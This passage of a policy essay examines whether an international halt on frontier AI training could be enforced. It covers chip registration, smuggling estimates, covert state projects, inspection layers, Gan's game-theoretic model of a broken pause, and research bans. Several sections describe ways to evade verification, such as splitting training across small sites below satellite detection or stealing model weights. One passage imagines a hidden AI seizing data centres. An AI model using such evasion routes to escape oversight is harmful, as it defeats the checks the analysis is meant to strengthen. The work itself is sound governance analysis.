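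This obstacle is more serious for a company trying to advance the frontier than for a holdout with sixteen chips. The holdout only needs methods that work at the scale of its own cluster, and it can test them at that scale. But its experiments and its final training run have to share the same hardware, so if it runs experiments for half the year, it has only half a year left for training.

A holdout may also not hear of every improvement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared methods raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, but that the compute needed for the same capability varied by up to 61-fold between developers. Some of that spread reflects luck and specialisation, but much useful knowledge evidently stays inside companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that secrecy could slow smaller developers considerably,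 but that they would eventually catch up if any shared progress continued. During a halt, companies that had stopped training would have less to publish, although staff who left could take what they knew with them.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute requirement falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is clearly right at 60-fold a year, because six months of progress would cut the requirement nearly eightfold. At 3-fold a year, six months would cut it only 1.7-fold, and governments would have more time to decide what to restrict, though they wouldn't know in advance how fast the requirement would fall.

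### An unknown target

A halt aims to prevent systems much more dangerous than the 2025 models people already use every day, though estimating the computing power needed to match those models is convenient. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce such a dangerous system, and they give this as a reason for setting the limits low.

This uncertainty could change the wait by years. Under the formula, if a dangerous system needs 100 times the compute of the 2025 model, the sixteen-chip cluster has to wait another 4.2 years if the required compute falls threefold a year, or 1.1 years if it falls 60-fold. If the system needs a hundredth as much compute as the 2025 model, the wait shortens by the same amount. These adjustments assume a constant rate, but once the holdout passes the best existing model, it has nothing left to copy and the slower frontier rate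 applies.

The date of the halt matters for the same reason. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that it would be about 3,000 times higher by 2030 if the trend continued. A later halt would therefore leave holdouts much more capable models to copy at the fast rate, and a smaller gap, if any, between those models and a dangerous one.

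Training compute may also be the wrong thing to measure. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer. If that were enough to make an existing model dangerous, limits on training would come too late. Barnett suggests that such heavy use might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching, but this depends on how much extra computation the model would need to become dangerous.

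### A brain-like approach

Every estimate so far describes language models and their close relatives. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that learns more like a brain. He thinks it would not depend on huge training datasets and would need "very little compute" to develop from a blank state to AGI. If he is right, a limit of sixteen H100s might be far too high as soon as someone discovers the method.

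The human brain is the main reason to take this seriously, since it learns an enormous amount on about 20 watts of power. One common but very rough guess is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, twenty years of human life would come to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the draft agreement's limit and would take the sixteen-chip cluster about three years. If the guess is a hundred times too high, the cluster could do it in eleven days, and if it is a hundred times too low, the cluster would need about three centuries.

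Byrnes also expects little warning. He believes that once people know what they are trying to build, they quickly get close to the most efficient way of building it. For example, he estimates that improvements to the core learning method of language models since 2018, not counting the transformer itself, have reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten in total. A new approach might similarly go from barely working to nearly as efficient as it can be, without the years of gradual improvement that would alert governments. He grants that this analogy is not strong evidence and that he has never trained a language model.

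There are good reasons to doubt the prediction. Evolution has already shaped how a child's brain learns, and engineers don't know how to reproduce that starting point. Finding out how might take a great many experiments, some of them large, even if the finished method ran on a few chips. The history of the transformer is also evidence against the prediction. Older designs can be more efficient than the transformer when compute is limited, and its great advantage appeared only as developers used more compute. Finally, a way to build general intelligence with little compute would be immensely valuable, but nobody has demonstrated one yet.

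None of this rules out a dramatically more efficient approach, and the measured rates of progress don't help predict when someone might discover one. Barnett calls such an approach speculative, but he also classes it as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a published method, though they can, at least in principle, collect chips that have already been sold.

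## Can the chips be found and kept from holdouts?

Governments may be able to control AI chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and MIRI says that nearly all of this production comes from a couple of plants. TSMC relies on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on a chip. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are its main makers. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies worked together, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

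Chips are also easier to track than data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Such a centre may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

To control chips, officials register new ones at the factory, locate those already sold, gather them into sites that inspectors can visit, and check what they are running. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that the search for existing chips would be the first of the controls to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

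### Registering new chips

Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production by closing only a handful of factories. A secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. That may change if simpler chips become good enough for dangerous work, but even a simple factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied. Theft in transit would also matter more if a few hundred chips were enough for a violation.

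China already has a partial supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes some of them. According to IFP, an American think tank, China still needs foreign high-bandwidth memory and deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which are an older type than EUV. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips at its factories. If it stayed out, other countries could withhold the memory and machines, but the machines already in China would presumably keep working for some time.

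### Finding the chips already sold

Sales records are the best starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million, approximately, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Chips with known owners may still be in unknown locations.

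404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI looks for datacenters. Its researchers read permits and other local documents, then examine satellite images for cooling equipment, which is usually outside or on the roof. They estimate the site's power use from the number and size of the fans, then use that to estimate its computing capacity. The estimate of cooling capacity can be too high or too low by a factor of two.

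By November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. This low figure is weak evidence of what governments could find, because the researchers used public sources and concentrated on the largest sites. But they warn that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might inform on them. At the same rate, a cluster of 16 H100s would draw only about 16 kilowatts, so inspectors would have to find it through records or informants. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without other governments' help.

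Future chips could also report where they are. In one design that Scher and Thiergart discuss, servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies. A quick reply means the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Existing chips would need an extra processor, which an owner who wanted to hide them would be very unlikely to install. Physical inspections need no new technology, so inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments give them access.

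### Gathering the chips and checking their use

Under the MIRI draft, governments would use sales records, inspections and heat signatures to find chips, then buy them or have them moved to monitored sites. Gathering the chips in a few places makes inspection cheaper and lets officials cut power to a whole site at once. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only MIRI's includes this kind of consolidation.

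Inspectors would then have to tell permitted work from forbidden training without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. The working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

| Layer | How it works | What exists and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Some chips have basic versions; designs that rival states could trust still need development |
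| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Developers still need to build suitable taps, analysis methods and trusted computers |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Researchers still need better models of power use and tests for faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Governments could start soon; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
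| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Governments could start soon; success depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Agencies already do this, but third parties can't easily check their findings |

In principle, any one of these layers could verify compliance if fully built, and a cheat would have to get past all of them. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, six would catch it 98% of the time and three would catch it 88% of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. An agreement signed now would therefore depend mainly on the three human layers, which are not very independent because a small and loyal team might defeat all of them. The scheme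 is also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it is less useful for small clusters.

The missing technology may not take long to develop. Astral Codex Ten says the equipment Plan A relies on could be ready in one to two years. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses network taps and doesn't require a chip that both sides trust. Separate hardware does the heavy work of rerunning declared computations, so only small, simple devices must be secured against tampering.

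Another option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes up little space. Training across many groups would require sending far more data. Sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second. Compression would shorten this, perhaps by a lot, so inspectors would still need other checks.

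Governments can halt training without waiting for any of this. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips whose use nobody can verify would stay off, and inspectors would confirm this. That would be expensive for the owners, but it would work with existing technology.

### Could inspectors find 98.5% of the chips?

Plan A estimates that the American and Chinese governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the governments would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide because some use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They would then trace the other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

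A figure of 98.5% is far higher than the 78% that Epoch AI traced to owners, but Epoch AI had to rely on public information. Governments could demand sales records, question staff and search buildings. If both governments wanted the search to succeed, they might well reach 98.5%.

The estimate is harder to believe if either government wants to hide chips. A sales record shows only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips or may falsely report that they broke. The records for chips that Huawei designed and SMIC made are in China, so American inspectors would need Chinese cooperation to check them. Either government could also hide chips during the negotiations, before the first inspection.

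Smuggled chips make the problem worse. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. To miss no more than 1.5% of that total, or about 30,000 H100e, inspectors would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled compute, even if they found every other chip in China. However, Plan A does not begin until the late 2020s, when these chips should be a smaller part of China's stock, and a Chinese government that wanted the agreement could declare them.

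### Smuggling and China's own supply

Epoch AI based its estimate on indictments, investigative journalism and the number of dealers selling banned chips in China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In another, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing the two counts reveals a gap of about 50,000 chips, but nobody has publicly established where they went. If they are missing, they amount to roughly 111,000 H100e.

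Smuggling appears to have tripled in a year, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Both figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess what share of diverted chips is discovered. Its central guess is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate for the two years combined was lower, at 452,000 H100e, partly because it assumed that fewer of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

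China's legal imports and domestic production total about 1.2 million H100e through 2025, according to Epoch AI. Imports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, account for about 220,000 of these. These totals exclude chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which American rules generally allow.

This record may exaggerate how many chips would leak under an agreement that included China. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise openly, and the Chinese government has little reason to help enforce American export controls. Under a joint agreement, both governments would be trying to stop the trade, at least officially. But chips already smuggled into China would still be there.

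### Spreading training over many sites

A holdout could make its chips harder to find by spreading them across many buildings. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange updates over very fast connections. But developers can train over long distances by training a separate copy of the model at each site for a while, then combining compressed updates from all the sites.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Each would use roughly 5 megawatts, which is below the level that satellites reliably detect, and twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips. Nobody has publicly come close to doing this at frontier scale. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run at about 0.1% of that scale. A state could probably do better, because it could own every site and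 connect them with dedicated cables. But it would also need more buildings, deliveries and technicians, any of which might reveal the project.

### Why the number matters more than the share

The compute needed for a training run does not depend on how many chips the rest of the world has. About 40,000 H100e, running at 40% of full speed, could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, the amount that the previous section assumed for a leading 2025 model. If inspectors found 98.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain outside control. If the world's stock grew tenfold before inspections began, finding the same share would leave about 3 million, and inspectors would have to find 99.85% to keep the number at 300,000.

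Starting early therefore helps even if inspectors don't get better at searching. Once factories register every new chip, they can keep making chips, and the hidden stock can grow only through theft.

Epoch AI judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap with large American companies. This is reassuring about competition between the two countries, but a halt could fail even if holdouts obtained far fewer chips.

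A holdout's share of the world's compute does matter if the danger comes from a military or economic advantage. A Plan A author argued in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that 100,000 hidden chips would not give their owner much advantage under the plan, because everyone else would have far more compute. The same 100,000 chips might give a large advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. But more compute would protect the others only if their AI systems could stop whatever the hidden project built.

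### Wear and obsolescence

MIRI expects the chips outside an agreement to dwindle as they break down and become obsolete, but gives no rate. A commenter on Plan A guessed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If a hidden project lost a fifth of its chips each year and couldn't replace them, a stock of 100,000 would fall to about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. If it lost only 5% a year, it would still have about 77,000 after five years and 60,000 after ten. The project could also keep some chips switched off as spares.

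Chips don't slow down with age, and they become obsolete only because other people have better ones. If a halt stopped chip production everywhere, hidden chips would keep their relative value for as long as they worked. Falling compute needs could also outweigh the loss of chips. If the compute needed for a task fell by two-thirds each year, a project that lost a fifth of its chips annually could still do more every year.

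### How many chips could a holdout hide?

Nobody has good data on how many chips a private group could hide. The smuggling cases and the costs suggest that one could plausibly hide roughly a few dozen to a thousand, and a very rich one might manage several thousand. At MIRI's 2025 price, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million, and they would need about a megawatt of power. Most of the individual smugglers and small companies in Epoch AI's list handled between 400 and 10,000 chips, but they passed them on to customers. A group that wanted to use that many itself would have to house and run them for months without its own government noticing.

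A weak state could protect its project from local police and inspectors, so it might hide several thousand to a few tens of thousands of chips, especially if it bought them before the agreement began. One commenter on Plan A doubted that anyone except the United States and China could hide 100,000. The gap in Megaspeed's inventory suggests that a middleman might divert 50,000, but a poor country would find it much harder to pay for that many, power them and keep them running in secret.

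A strong state could probably hide between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand H100e. Epoch AI believes 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China. If inspectors found 90% of them, about 66,000 would remain, and if they found only half, 330,000 would. If the smuggled total were at the top of Epoch AI's range, finding half would leave 800,000. The United States might hide at least as many, because its companies own millions more chips than Chinese companies do, although better sales records would make the American companies' chips easier to trace.

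## How far could a hidden project get before others acted?

A state that has hidden several hundred thousand chips still needs time to build something dangerous with them, and other states may find and stop the project before it finishes. Let T be the time the project needs, D the time before anyone discovers it, and ℓ the time the others then take to respond effectively. They stop it if

D + ℓ < T

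The response window is therefore T − D. Better inspections shorten D, while fewer chips or slower research lengthen T.

Estimates of T differ widely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a covert Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country that broke a joint pause could overtake its rival in 12 months, or in less than six if it waited two years before cheating.

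### Plan A's covert project

One branch of the Plan A scenario follows a Chinese government that cheats. A co-author of the plan explained in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. A reader took the branch to mean that the project reaches top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms the best human experts in every field, in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044.

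The plan's supplement on covert projects allows for more chips. It estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal and acted competently. That would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median estimate of about 1.5 million.

The two figures are compatible because the 500,000 assumed in one story lies inside the interval for what China could divert, which has a median of 1.5 million. One author noted that the median does not account for detection. Astral Codex Ten describes China as hiding 1.5% of its compute, which would be 500,000 H100e if China owned a sixth of the world's stock. Still, the story's project has only a third of the median compute, so it is a fairly favourable case for the inspectors.

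### Enough compute for what?

500,000 H100e running at 40% of full speed deliver about 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, twelve times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumed earlier for a leading 2025 model. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* implies that the largest model trained before its publication used slightly less, about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The covert project could repeat either run in about a month, so a lack of compute for runs of that size can't explain a ten-year wait. The wait depends on how much more compute and research superintelligence would take.

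A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* noted that the fictional company in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create its most advanced AI. Epoch AI calculated that an all-out US national project could manage a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. With unchanged methods, the covert project would need about 6 years to reach the first of these rough reference points and 32 years to reach the second.

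The hidden project's methods would presumably improve. One of the plan's authors imagined a different hidden project, in a world without a chip industry, that had made "an OOM or two" (one or two orders of magnitude) of algorithmic progress in about ten years. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 10- to 100-fold over the decade, or by a factor of 1.26 to 1.58 each year. The table shows how many years it would take until a one-year run would be enough, at those rates and at two faster ones from the range that researchers have estimated for the whole industry.

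| Yearly fall in compute needed | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 500,000 H100e | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 1.5 million H100e | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 500,000 H100e | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 8.0 | 3.2 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| 1.58-fold | 4.0 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

These waits are optimistic for the project, because they assume that its chips never fail and that it needs none of them for experiments. The company in *AI 2027* also had many AI systems doing research by the time it did its final work, and a covert project would have to create its own. A hidden team, with fewer people, would probably also improve its methods more slowly than the whole industry has. But if either target is about right, even a threefold yearly improvement would let the project finish in a few years. An estimate of more than a decade is therefore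 right only if research slows down a great deal.

### Why should one year's work take ten?

In the version of the scenario where everyone keeps racing, companies reach superintelligence in 2031. The pause takes full effect early in 2030, about a year before that. A critic in the announcement thread asked why the covert project should need more than ten years to do the remaining year's work, especially since Plan A would require the legal companies to publish their research.

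The author who replied said that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the project would have far less of it than the companies. The project might obtain leaked algorithms, but not the chips inside guarded data centres. Plan A therefore lets the legal companies advance mainly by adding chips, and aims to hold back progress in algorithms. The next section considers whether governments could do this.

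The reply is reasonable, though the number of years depends on how research progress scales with compute. In this scenario, about 100 million H100e were doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the industry's work. That surely overstates the time, since much of the industry's work is duplicated. If progress rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would need 14 years, and with the cube root, about six.

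The estimate also depends on what the hidden project is compared with. A commenter speaking for the Plan A team in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* said the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the speed of progress scales with the square root of compute, the project would need about five and a half years to match one year of those laboratories' progress.

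The critic also asked why the covert project wouldn't start from the expert-level AI systems that people worldwide would be using by the mid-2030s. The team's commenter replied that monitors would be watching how people used these systems, so the project would find it very hard to use them for AI research unnoticed.

It could instead steal a copy of a model and run it on its own chips. Astral Codex Ten says the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's parameters over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These precautions might well stop a disloyal employee or a foreign spy, but they would be less reliable against a government that has the data centre on its territory and controls many of the people who work there. A project that obtained a copy would begin with its own expert researchers, and T could fall from a decade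 to perhaps a year or two.

### The chance of discovery

The team's best guess is that a covert project has around a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. The chance of reaching superintelligence by then must be lower. The team puts the chance of the deal itself breaking down or degrading at about 50%, roughly five times the chance of a covert project reaching TED-AI.

The 10% is a judgement based on the team's model of AI progress, and it depends on how fast the project moves as well as on inspection. Suppose inspectors have a 21% chance each year of discovering a project. A project that needs ten years then has about a 10% chance of finishing undiscovered, while one that needs three years has about a 50% chance. If the team has overestimated T, the project would finish sooner than expected and be more likely to escape discovery.

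The team expects covert projects to become easier to detect over time. In the announcement thread, one author said that by 2040 the governments would be very confident that no covert project existed, because of lie detectors and methods of monitoring computers without exposing private data. The author thought inspectors would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e even without this technology. Another author estimated a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would arrive during a pause at expert-level AI. They may arrive too late to catch a project that gets going quickly.

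One participant, who favoured dismantling the chip industry instead, put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. If the chance were 70% over ten years, that would be about 11% a year, and a three-year project would go undetected about 70% of the time.

The same participant argued that the others might still be able to respond after the project had succeeded. Unless its AI could build unbeatable weapons from almost nothing, it would first need factories, robots and more chips, which other states could see and bomb. The participant thought responding would be easier in a world with few computers and little automation. Under Plan A, by contrast, the hidden AI could try to seize some of the huge existing data centres and robot factories. This argument extends T beyond the end of training only if the AI needs heavy industry, and governments could not be sure in advance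 that it would.

### Gan's model of a broken pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries that have agreed to pause together. One is six months ahead of the other. The follower makes progress in two ways, by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. If G is the gap in capability, then

follower's progress per month = own research + δG

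In his example δ is 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to learn, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. With own research at a constant rate a, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If diffusion is initially about four times as fast as own research, T is twice the original lead, so a leader six months ahead would have 12 months. Gan took both durations from the AI Futures Project's estimates and chose the other numbers to fit them.

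When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their stock of computers keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to catch up. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

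A fixed standard of inspection can therefore become inadequate. Suppose the countries agree at the outset that inspectors must find any violation within a year. If the follower cheats from month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

Gan defines the response window as T − ℓ, where T is the catch-up time and ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Unlike T − D, this window starts when the violation begins, and its end is the deadline for discovering the violation. His main example assumes an instant restart, so the window equals the catch-up time.

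### The cost of monitoring

Gan tests whether the countries would keep such an agreement by assigning each of them four possible payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it keeps pausing while its rival advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Monitoring produces m discoveries a month on average, at random times. If the window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and both countries then race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

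m ≥ 0.383 / w

where 0.383 is ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)]. At the start of the pause, when w is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. That gives only a 32% chance of discovery in time, and inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a violation. It is enough to deter a government with these payoffs, because being caught would cost it so much.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, by 27m in Gan's model, where m is the monthly rate of discovery. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than accept the monitoring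 required.

Changing one assumption at a time moves this date considerably.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors verify that both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
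| The leader's opportunity to cheat also grows with compute | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and does not learn from it | Never worthwhile |

Gan's example pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so this particular temptation to cheat disappears and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation therefore lasts for the whole period the model covers.

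### How much the dates mean

Gan says the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He says the values he gives to survival and to strategic control are not based on evidence, and he also chose the monitoring cost and the 12-month window for detecting a cheating leader. The model's more general result is that catch-up time falls if the cheat's compute keeps growing and everything else stays the same.

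The critical window and the length of the pause depend heavily on the price of monitoring. At 27 per unit, neither country will buy enough monitoring to make more than one discovery every 18 months on average. Inspectors permanently stationed in every large data centre might notice a forbidden training run within a month. If the countries could afford that, the critical window would be less than two weeks, and the pause could last much longer. Nobody has run such inspections, so their price and speed are unknown, but the figure of 27 is no better supported.

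Gan's standard of deterrence is also weak. When m is just high enough to meet it, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for in the example. Governments that believed one violation could end the world would want the stricter standard, but they would also be willing to spend much more.

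When Gan replaces the risks in the game with those from his own simulation, cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the simulation, a race started at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, against 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. The leader would therefore rather let the follower get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work. If Gan lowers the basic risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, a pause is worth less to both countries and cooperation ends almost at once.

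This shows a limit of the game for anyone who wants to prevent ASI. The only response it allows is to resume the race, the outcome that supporters of a halt wanted to avoid. They would want to stop the violator, with sanctions or by damaging its facilities, but the game doesn't include that option.

Being overtaken may not be a disaster either. In Gan's simulation, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader reaches TED-AI first, at month 39.6. Overtaking is decisive only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead, for example by launching a military or cyber attack before the leader recovers.

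### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Plan A's project has a small hidden stock of chips that it can't easily replenish, and it has to reach superintelligence. Gan's follower has its whole national programme, with compute that doubles twice a year, and only has to overtake a rival that isn't advancing.

Gan's equations can show how much of the difference comes from compute. He calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. If the follower had only a two-hundredth of the leader's compute, which is the ratio between Plan A's hidden project and the rest of the world's AI research, the same formula gives 28 months, assuming its small stock of compute still doubles every six months. If the stock stayed fixed, catching up would take about six years, and reaching superintelligence would take longer. Plan A's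 long estimate therefore depends on a small hidden stock and slow algorithmic progress, while Gan's short one assumes the cheat has a large and growing stock.

Both kinds of violation could occur under the same agreement. A government might run a small covert project for years, or it might expel the inspectors and take over the legal data centres on its territory. A takeover would be obvious almost immediately, so nearly all of T would remain for a response, but T would be much shorter.

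Plan A keeps adding chips to legal data centres, which makes a hidden stock less important but also lets a government that seizes those data centres advance faster. If the countries stopped adding chips during the pause, catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. Plan A instead relies on putting the data centres where the other side could destroy them.

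## Can the research that helps holdouts be slowed?

A covert project with few chips needs a decade or more only if algorithms improve slowly. Faster improvement would also make its chips harder to find, because it would need fewer of them. Inspectors could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100e, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the compute needed for a dangerous system fell threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 100 in a little over four years.

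Slowing research would help even if some of it continued. The same hundredfold fall would take 11 years if the requirement fell 1.5-fold a year, and 25 years at 1.2-fold. Limits on chips already slow some research, because researchers can't test methods that help only in large training runs. That leaves research that needs only small computers. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about sudden discoveries, since a steady fall would at least warn governments that their controls were weakening.

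### A ban on research

The MIRI draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, the design of better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. More efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide because it uses less electricity. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. An international office would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring.

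Coalition members would not be allowed to help prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it. This rule is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI says the rule would still apply to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue the work would risk arrest. The coalition would also fund safer work for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Governments took a similar approach in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

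To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Auditors would work inside organisations whose work resembled restricted research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. These inspections would help with companies that declare their training runs, but not with covert projects, which would not declare any.

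Scher and colleagues think this research can be slowed because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

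The smaller numbers are a reasonable guide to who could run a leading AI programme today, but a poor one to who might discover an efficient method during a ban lasting decades, since that person may still be at school. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on an alternative to current methods.

Informants are most useful against large teams. If each member of a covert team has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 100 has a 63% chance of being exposed that year and a team of ten has about a 10% chance. The draft tries to raise these odds by cancelling confidentiality agreements and offering asylum to informants and their families. It doesn't promise them money, partly because that might look like paying people to betray their country.

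Two other provisions would make it harder to expose a government that cheats. A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews, and few people would accuse it of cheating while its officials listened. Surprise inspections require consensus on the Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

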